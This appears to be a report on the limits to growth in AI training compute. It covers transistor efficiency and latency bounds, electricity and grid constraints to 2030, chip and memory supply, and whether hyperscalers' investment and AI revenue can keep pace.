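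Trends in cost are easier to separate from changes in precision. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. On this measure, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. An average over so few generations is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast. The measure also uses maximum throughput, and it counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheap compared with Nvidia's.

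### How efficient can transistors become?

Chips spend energy mainly on switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that today's kind of transistor could use per operation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage. The estimate for an ideal chip doing 4-bit arithmetic uses 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and the same number of wires. It also uses a range for each of the other quantities.

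| Quantity | Today | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length per transistor | about 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. Rubin is hardly closer to the limit, which by the same conversion is 150 to 310 times its efficiency, depending on the precision.

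Efficiency gains depend mainly on voltage, because the energy needed to charge a chip's wires is proportional to the voltage squared. Cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce that energy by a factor of 49, but cutting it to 0.5 would only about halve it. Some engineers think 0.5 volts is the practical minimum, because transistors at lower voltages leak too much current or deliver too little. The industry's 2022 roadmap also projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Efficiency could therefore stop improving at its present pace long before it reaches the limit.

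Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't cover chips that compute inside their memory, use light or analogue signals, or recover the energy stored in their transistors instead of losing it as heat. Developers would need to replace most of today's hardware to use such designs at scale.

Energy also sets a minimum price for computation. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years about $3,000, so buyers cared much more about the chip's price. If chips became almost free, electricity would be the main cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10²² 16-bit operations at the estimated limit of energy efficiency.

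### How large can a single training run get?

More efficient chips still have to be coordinated. As a developer divides a training run among more chips, each one works on smaller grids and does less arithmetic for every byte it moves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and found that utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 40 times Grok 4's training compute. Beyond this size, ten times as many chips would typically give only about five times the throughput.

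Delays set a harder limit. Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text, so one batch has to finish before the next can start. Within a batch, the data goes through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks of layers, each with two multiplications in each direction, which makes 400 consecutive steps. If each step takes at least 9 microseconds to start the calculation and pass on the result, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work.

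About 2.2 billion such batches fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for using computation efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which implies a model with roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, even with additional chips.

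Better hardware would move the point at which utilisation drops.

| Hardware | Run size at which utilisation drops (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| The fastest H100 links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both changes | 5 × 10³¹ |

The size of a batch matters even more. Doubling it would quadruple the largest possible run, because the model could train on twice as many tokens and have twice as many weights. But very large batches waste computation, since beyond a certain size, adding text barely improves each adjustment. Larger models can use larger batches, but how much larger is the main uncertainty. Under the baseline assumption, a run 1,000 times as large can use batches about three times as large. Results from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest about ten times, in which case the drop in utilisation would come at 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil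 and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic.

All these figures are theoretical, because a real test would take millions of chips. The simulation leaves out hardware failures, which makes it too favourable, but it also assumes algorithms much like those of 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the limit from delays, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, agrees with the simulation, but this is only mild support because Erdil worked at Epoch AI. Neither estimate limits total AI use, because copies of a finished model can serve different users without waiting for one another.

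### The Landauer limit

Thermodynamics limits the energy efficiency of any computer that erases information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If an ideal chip erased one bit for each of the 30 to 3,000 switches in a 4-bit operation, it could do between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 8,000 to 800,000 times Rubin's efficiency.

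Ordinary transistors will not reach the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times that energy, and charging the wires takes more. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the limit.

### Which limits could bind within ten years?

The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if recent growth continued. The calculations use growth rates of fivefold a year for training compute, the rate in *Trends in AI*, and 28% to 40% a year for efficiency.

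| Limit | Distance | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation drops in a single run on H100s | 40× Grok 4 | late 2027 |
| Delays stop a three-month run from growing | 40,000× Grok 4 | early 2032 |
| Present transistor technology | 150× to 310× Rubin | 15 to 23 years |
| Landauer limit | 8,000× to 800,000× Rubin | 27 to 55 years |

The first date is close, but faster networks already on sale could postpone the drop until runs reach about 10³⁰ FLOP. At 2024 rental prices, such a run would cost more than a trillion dollars, so developers may well run out of money before delays stop them. Very large runs will probably become harder to scale within a few years, but policymakers have no good reason to expect a sudden halt.

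The limit on transistor efficiency matters for a ten-year policy only in the pessimistic case, where it is five times lower than the central estimate and growth of 40% a year would reach it in about a decade. The Landauer limit is too distant to affect such a policy.

The end of gains from shorter numbers is likely to have a larger effect over those ten years. A chip's operations per joule would grow about 66-fold in a decade at 52% a year and about 12-fold at 28%, so efficiency would be far from fixed even at the slower rate. Before physics stops that growth, developers may run short of electricity or chips, which Epoch AI ranked in 2024 as the constraints likely to limit them first.

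## How much electricity can AI get by 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 400 times as much as the largest one publicly known today. Epoch checked that figure against four possible constraints: electrical power, chip production, training data and delays within the run.

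| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the run | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

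They concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

They estimated the power such a run needs by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's. But they expected better chips and numbers stored in fewer bits to make training eight times as efficient, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

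The estimate for linked sites is less certain. US data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Epoch AI set aside 60 GW for ordinary computing, which left 30 GW for AI. It then assumed that the largest company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. Because AI gets only what is left over, its 30 GW would almost double if total capacity grew by 20% a year instead of 15%.

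### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

A year later, Epoch AI worked with EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, on a forecast of how much power developers will want. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple relationship:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

When Epoch AI made its forecast, training compute for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The forecast assumes that each year hardware efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% and training runs will get 10% to 20% longer. The middle of those ranges gives 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold growth in power each year. Random draws from the ranges gave 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold growth. The largest runs used roughly 100 MW in early 2025, so Epoch AI expected them to draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Its survey of over 500 AI supercomputers pointed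 to 9 GW for the largest supercomputer in 2030.

The forecast is mostly above the historical trend of 2.2-fold a year because the researchers expect training runs to stop lengthening so quickly. Many already last over 100 days, and a developer who trains for more than about 15 months will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. But EPRI acknowledges that developers who can't make their runs longer might instead settle for less computation. The forecast also leaves out limits on supply, so it can't show that anyone will get 16 GW.

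The two studies are reasonably consistent. A gigawatt of Rubin chips can do 1.1 to 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, so a 200-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly 6 to 9 GW.

### Where construction stands in late 2026

The largest operating AI data centre is Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures cover computing equipment only, and Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, New Carlisle could draw about 1.2 GW. A single site has therefore reached the bottom of the 2024 range about four years early.

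The often-quoted seven-month doubling time for the largest data centre is for computing capacity, not power. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site grew 3.3-fold a year from August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power grows 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, which matches the 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency.

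Single sites may soon fall behind even the slower trend. If New Carlisle's present size doubled every ten months, it would reach 3.6 GW by May 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW. Someone could still announce a larger site and finish it in time, since the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A 4 GW site is plausible in 2030, but a 16 GW site would need more than twice the output of the largest US power plant.

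Total demand has more clearly exceeded the forecasts. EPRI assumed in a 2025 paper that AI data centres worldwide had 10 GW of capacity that year and could pass 100 GW by 2030. Epoch AI now puts capacity at the end of 2025 at about 30 GW. One year's growth can't explain a threefold gap, so the earlier figure was probably much too low. From 30 GW, capacity would need to grow only 27% a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030. Ostrovsky writes that the United States alone could need 100 GW by then if the trend continues, not far below the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025.

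The International Energy Agency (IEA) is more cautious. It measures the electricity that data centres consume, which is less than their capacity because they rarely run at full power. It projects that AI-focused data centres will use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 155 in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is an average draw of about 53 GW, up from 18 GW. The increase works out to about 25% a year, although consumption grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA thinks shortages of electrical equipment and chips make much faster growth before 2030 less likely. That argument is reasonable, but the IEA also underestimated solar power for more than a decade.

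### Why the grid takes years

Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States has plenty of electricity but can't always deliver a gigawatt to a particular site, such as a field in Texas. Before a utility connects such a large customer, engineers have to study whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load, including when other equipment fails. The grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune that thousands of parts have to work together and that the planning can take years. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, also reports his view that utilities "got out of practice" at building during some 25 years of nearly flat demand.

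If the grid can't carry the load, the utility has to build more of it. Some new lines need approval from 1,700 landowners. New power plants wait in a queue for their own grid studies. The table gives typical times from Epoch AI's 2024 study and from Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

| Step | Typical time in the US |
|---|---|
| Small gas turbines, from order to operation | 18 to 24 months |
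| Delivery of a large transformer | up to 2 years |
| Large, more efficient gas plant | 3 to 4 years |
| Queue to connect a new power plant | about 5 years |
| New transmission line | about 10 years |

Many of these steps can happen at the same time, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of their durations. But one missing transmission line can hold up a site that is otherwise ready, and a company that waited ten years for it would miss several generations of chips.

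### Getting power without waiting

The quickest way around the queue for a grid connection is to generate electricity on site. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. It rented generators, installed turbines before it had permits, and imported a dismantled power plant. The project also exposed neighbours to pollution, as levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis.

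On-site generation is harder at a larger scale. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden jumps in demand. The IEA calculates that it has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas plant. Only about a fifth of such projects in the United States have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. Because turbines are scarce, the IEA doubts that on-site generation will be faster for the industry as a whole.

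Epoch AI is more optimistic about turbines. Two of the three main manufacturers, GE Vernova and Siemens, plan to produce over 200 GW between them by 2030. But US buyers account for only about 20% to 40% of these companies' revenue. If that share held, US buyers would get 40 to 80 GW, and AI companies would have to compete for it with other power plant buyers. AI companies can outbid most of them, and are already buying small turbines derived from jet engines, which can cost over 50% more than standard ones but arrive much sooner.

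Solar panels are easy to buy, but they produce nothing at night, and two gigawatts of them would cover an area the size of Manhattan. Epoch AI counts only about a fifth of their rated capacity as useful to data centres. Batteries can power a site through short gaps in supply. They also smooth out swings in an AI data centre's demand, which can be larger than half the site's rated capacity and happen within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, but most batteries run down after a few hours, so they can't replace a power plant.

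A cheaper option is to use power plants that already exist. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoons, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the year. A Duke University study, discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, argues that the existing US system could therefore supply many more data centres. According to Epoch AI's summary of the research, the grid could take on 76 GW of data centres if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, at times when demand peaks. They would have to reduce their use by roughly a quarter, on average, during about 85 hours a year.

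Google has agreed to cut its data centres' demand when the grid is strained in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried this on anything like this scale. Grid operators also need to be sure that data centres will cut their demand during a heatwave. When PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a scheme that could become mandatory, technology companies objected. Spare capacity also doesn't help a site whose local power lines are full.

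Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of text, and the sites then exchange their updates to the model. The volume of data slows this exchange more than the distance does. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, signals need only about 0.11 seconds to make the two trips required. Epoch AI calculated that for a model with 16 trillion weights, one large network switch of 2024 would take about five seconds per exchange, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With many switches working in parallel, and faster ones by 2030, the limit rises to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

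Google has trained its Gemini models across several metropolitan areas and has reportedly linked data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Long-distance links need extensive fibre and make training less efficient, so developers have little reason to use them while they can still find a large enough site.

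### Signs of strain

The most quoted evidence that the grid can't keep up comes from Howden, a broker that earns money by arranging insurance against the risks it describes. Arshad reports Howden's finding that, since 2000, power to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%. The comparison sounds worse than it is because data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. A 19% rise in their demand therefore equals about 1% of the grid, half of what the grid adds in a year. At these rates, data centres would not need all of the new capacity until about 2030. Leaving no new capacity for other customers is still a serious problem, and AI demand is growing much faster than 19% a year.

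Data centre delays are common. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports an estimate that 30% to 50% of the large-scale US capacity planned for 2026 will be late. The estimate comes from Currence, a firm that sells information about energy projects. Developers had scheduled about 16 GW for the year, but by July only 5 GW was under construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so if the other 11 GW, almost 70% of the total, really hadn't been started, Currence's estimate is too low. However, many of these projects may never have been serious, because announcing a data centre costs little and developers have reason to announce more than they can build. An executive at the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that 50% to 60% of projects would miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers count on.

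Local opposition has become a separate obstacle. In July, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, lasting one year, and 127 other US jurisdictions have similar bans, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Opposition and other problems blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. In one survey, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. On 3 November, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

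The main complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity bills, and there is some basis for it. Arshad describes work by Cornell University researchers, who estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025. On the four grids they studied, data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused. But Ostrovsky cites an earlier study which found that states with growing demand tended to have lower retail prices, because more customers shared the fixed costs. Some states now require data centres to supply their own power, which protects other customers but adds to the demand for turbines.

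After the midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned US data centre capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Orennia sells analysis to clients concerned about such risks. The 191 GW is nearly twice what AI is likely to need nationwide by 2030, and about equal to all the capacity Currence has counted in announcements since 2024. Developers could lose half of those projects and still have enough left. The concentration in three states matters more than the total, because Texas in particular has been one of the easier places to build.

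### Higher prices, delays and hard limits

If a shortage of electricity only raises its price, it will hardly slow AI, because power is a small part of what a data centre costs. Epoch AI uses a figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of capacity built, including chips. The Abilene site's cost of well over $40 billion for a planned 1.2 GW suggests slightly more. In 2024, data centres paid about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table covers a 1 GW site assumed to run at full power for five years.

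| Cost of a 1 GW data centre | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Construction and equipment, including chips | 30 |
| Five years of electricity at 8.7 cents | 3.8 |
| Five years of electricity at three times that price | 11.4 |
| Building 1.7 GW of its own gas plant at $900 per kilowatt | 1.5 |

Electricity makes up about 11% of the five-year total, so tripling its price would raise that total by only 22%. But if the $30 billion investment loses its value evenly over five years, each month that the finished site stands idle wastes $500 million. An owner would therefore do better to pay triple for all five years than to wait 16 months for cheap power. This estimate slightly overstates the loss from waiting, since buildings outlast chips and a sensible owner wouldn't install the chips until power was nearly available. The gas plant in the last row would also cost more today because turbines are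 scarce, but even at double the price it would add only a tenth to the cost of construction.

Power may not stay this small a share of the cost. The 2024 study projected that chips would become cheaper faster than they became more efficient, so a dollar spent on chips in 2030 would buy hardware that needs twice as much power. Supplying that power would then cost about 40% as much as the chips, up from about 20%, and a tripling of electricity prices would add much more to AI companies' costs.

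Delays do more harm. If capacity would otherwise double every ten months, a six-month delay to every project leaves about a third less capacity at any given date, and a one-year delay leaves 56% less. Capacity would still grow at the same rate unless the delays kept getting longer. Epoch AI expects power shortages to add months to construction, not years. It made that forecast before this year's moratoria and ballot measures, and the forecast now looks slightly optimistic for the United States.

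Only a limit that money can't get around would stop growth altogether. A local ban stops one project, but the developer can usually move to another county, state or country. A national ban, or bans in most of the places with good grid connections, could be such a limit. Physical supply could also become a hard limit at a much larger scale, since Epoch AI thought in 2024 that adding more than about 100 GW for AI would take unprecedented effort. These limits don't rule out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which needs 6 to 9 GW. A company could get that much power by linking several sites and starting to build by about 2028, but a 16 GW run by 2030 looks unlikely.

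## Can chip production and investment keep growing?

AI chips are already in short supply, though in 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), leaders at most major AI companies have publicly complained that they can't buy as many as they want. But a shortage doesn't mean that supply has stopped growing, since demand may just be growing faster.

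### Where the shortages are

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but outsource nearly all of the manufacturing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the dies. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging method called CoWoS. TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so extra chips take months to arrive even when every factory has spare capacity.

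Packaging ran short first. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The shortage eased as TSMC expanded. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

Memory then became the tightest constraint. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were taking nearly all the world's HBM, partly because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the machines. If the shortage lasts that long despite such offers,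 money alone evidently can't add capacity much faster.

Logic dies could be the next constraint on AI chip production. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced ones, but AI chips used only about 12% of that supply in 2025. AI chip designers who wanted more could outbid phone and PC makers instead of waiting for a new factory, though they couldn't do this indefinitely. Suppose AI's use of advanced wafers grows 70% a year and total capacity grows 20% (both rates are invented). AI's share would then rise from 12% in 2025 to about half in 2029 and nearly all in 2031.

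In October TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors that demand still far exceeded supply. He couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion this year and plans 13 new factories in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere. One of them, announced in October, will make the 3-nanometre chips that Nvidia's Rubin needs. TSMC expects it to start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. A second factory in Arizona has been built but won't start production until the third quarter of 2027, because engineers are still installing its equipment.

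ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of one type of that equipment, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. It can make about 65 of the standard model in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines, and is looking into another 30% for 2028, to about 110. Even so, ASML warned in October that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI*, 2026).

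Growth of 30% a year is less limiting than it seems for an industry whose computing power more than doubles annually, because new machines add to those already running, AI chips use only part of what the machines produce, and each generation of chips does more arithmetic per wafer. EUV supply is more likely to become a serious constraint once AI companies have little capacity left to take from phone makers.

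### How fast chip sales are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold.

Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from revenue, estimated prices and whatever the companies, analysts and journalists reveal about volumes. If a company sold $10 billion of a chip that costs $40,000, for example, it sold 250,000 of them. *AI Chip Sales* then converts each type of chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its maximum 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s.

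Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's are the most reliable and Amazon's the least. The method also counts chips on delivery, though some then wait for a data centre. But an error that stays the same from year to year wouldn't change the growth rate, so the growth estimate of 2.5 is more trustworthy than any single quarter's total. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, whose sales the company had not yet booked in July.

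Slower percentage growth still means larger additions because the base is much bigger. The first two rows of the table are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia and Google. The last two assume 2.5-fold growth.

| First quarter | H100 equivalents sold | Growth in a year | Increase in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 117,000 | | |
| 2024 | 693,000 | 5.9× | 576,000 |
| 2025, on trend | 1.7 million | 2.5× | 1.0 million |
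| 2026, on trend | 4.3 million | 2.5× | 2.6 million |

Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly three times what Nvidia and Google together sold in early 2024.

The largest training runs are growing faster than this, at four to five times a year. This is possible because each one uses only a small share of the world's chips, about 2.5% of installed capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind. If training runs grow fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% in 2030. No company is likely to obtain close to 80% of the world's AI chips, let alone use them all for training instead of serving customers. Unless chip supply grows faster, the growth of training runs will therefore have to slow towards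 that of chip supply before 2030.

### Who pays for the chips

Much of the money comes from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the cloud and internet companies known as hyperscalers. Analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). A company can pay for data centres out of its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before any investment. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. When it turns negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

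Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' financial filings from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date shifts that estimate by about three months. On these trends, Alphabet's spending would overtake its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's would do so later that year, but The Next Web reported in October that both companies already had negative free cash flow.

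All five companies are still profitable. A company spends cash on a data centre when it builds it, but deducts the cost from its profits over the years it uses the equipment. The five can therefore report healthy profits while running short of cash, and lenders will usually finance a profitable company for quite a while.

How much financing would they need? Suppose capital spending and operating cash flow both equal $730 billion in 2026 and each continues on its trend. After *t* years the gap, in billions of dollars, is:

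gap = 730 × (1.70ᵗ − 1.23ᵗ)

That gives about $340 billion in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028. The 2027 amount looks manageable. The five raised $255 billion from shares and bonds in roughly the first five months of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares, and all but Oracle have large cash reserves, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports. FactSet (2026) reports that they are also leasing more, which only postpones the payments. Finding $1 trillion in 2028, and more than twice that in 2029, would be much harder. The trends leave out any extra cash that the new data centres earn, so the outcome depends largely on whether customers pay enough for AI.

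### How much customers pay for AI

AI revenue has been growing faster than capital spending, though from a far lower base. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a pace of eightfold a year. The figures exclude Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, and Todd thought its growth might slow once it had caught up with OpenAI.

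News about OpenAI since then has been less encouraging. Fortune reported in December that the company's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. Newspapers had put it at $70 billion in September, but that figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios's October article *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

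The dispute is over how developers should report revenue when a cloud company sells access to their models. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer can report either $100 or $80. The $100 is the better measure of what customers will pay for AI, and so of whether AI can eventually cover the cost of its chips. The $80 is what the developer has to spend. Adding the $100 to the cloud company's own revenue would count $20 twice.

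Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. When a developer rents computing power with investors' money, the payment becomes part of a hyperscaler's cash flow. If investors lost confidence in the developers, the hyperscalers would lose part of their cash flow just when they needed it to replace outside funding.

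### When spending would reach 5% of world output

Take world output as $120 trillion in 2026, growing 5% a year in dollars. Capital spending of $730 billion is then 0.61% of the total. If spending grows by a factor *g* each year, its share after *t* years is:

share = 0.61% × (*g* / 1.05)ᵗ

The table compares the present growth rate of 70% with half that rate and with 23%, the rate at which operating cash flow is growing. The last column assumes that computing power per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the rate since 2023.

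| Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output in 2030 | First year above 5% | Doubling time of new computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $6.1 trillion | 4.2% | 2031 | 9 months |
| 35% | $2.4 trillion | 1.7% | 2035 | 12 months |
| 23% | $1.7 trillion | 1.1% | 2040 | 14 months |

The nine months in the first row matches the trend in chip sales, although that estimate comes from different data. At 70% a year, spending would exceed world output in 2037, so this growth can't last much more than a decade unless the economy starts growing far faster. *AI in 2030* cites a simple economic model in which spending a double-digit share of world output would be worthwhile, but only if a large enough training run could automate all work.

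The other two rows show that the doubling time changes little if spending only keeps pace with cash flow. That result depends on chips continuing to deliver more computation per dollar. If computation per dollar doubles only every two and a half years, its slower rate since the early 2010s, the doubling time rises from 14 months to 17. Shortages could also reduce how much computing power the money buys, since a bigger budget may just push up the price of HBM when it is sold out. Todd found that the price of renting computing power, which had been falling about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026.

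### Growth to 2030 or an earlier correction?

*AI in 2030* concludes that training compute can keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. It finds no decisive obstacle in chips, power or data, and identifies investment as the biggest uncertainty. The paper's case for continued investment is that AI revenue was tripling every year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and that companies had already committed to the next generation of data centres, through 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds continued growth in these inputs feasible to about 2030.

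So far the study's forecasts have been too low. It projected that installed computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year, a little below the actual rate, and revenue has more than tripled. But both reports predate this year's tightening of cash flow, and both assess whether growth is feasible, which is an easier test than whether investors will choose to fund it.

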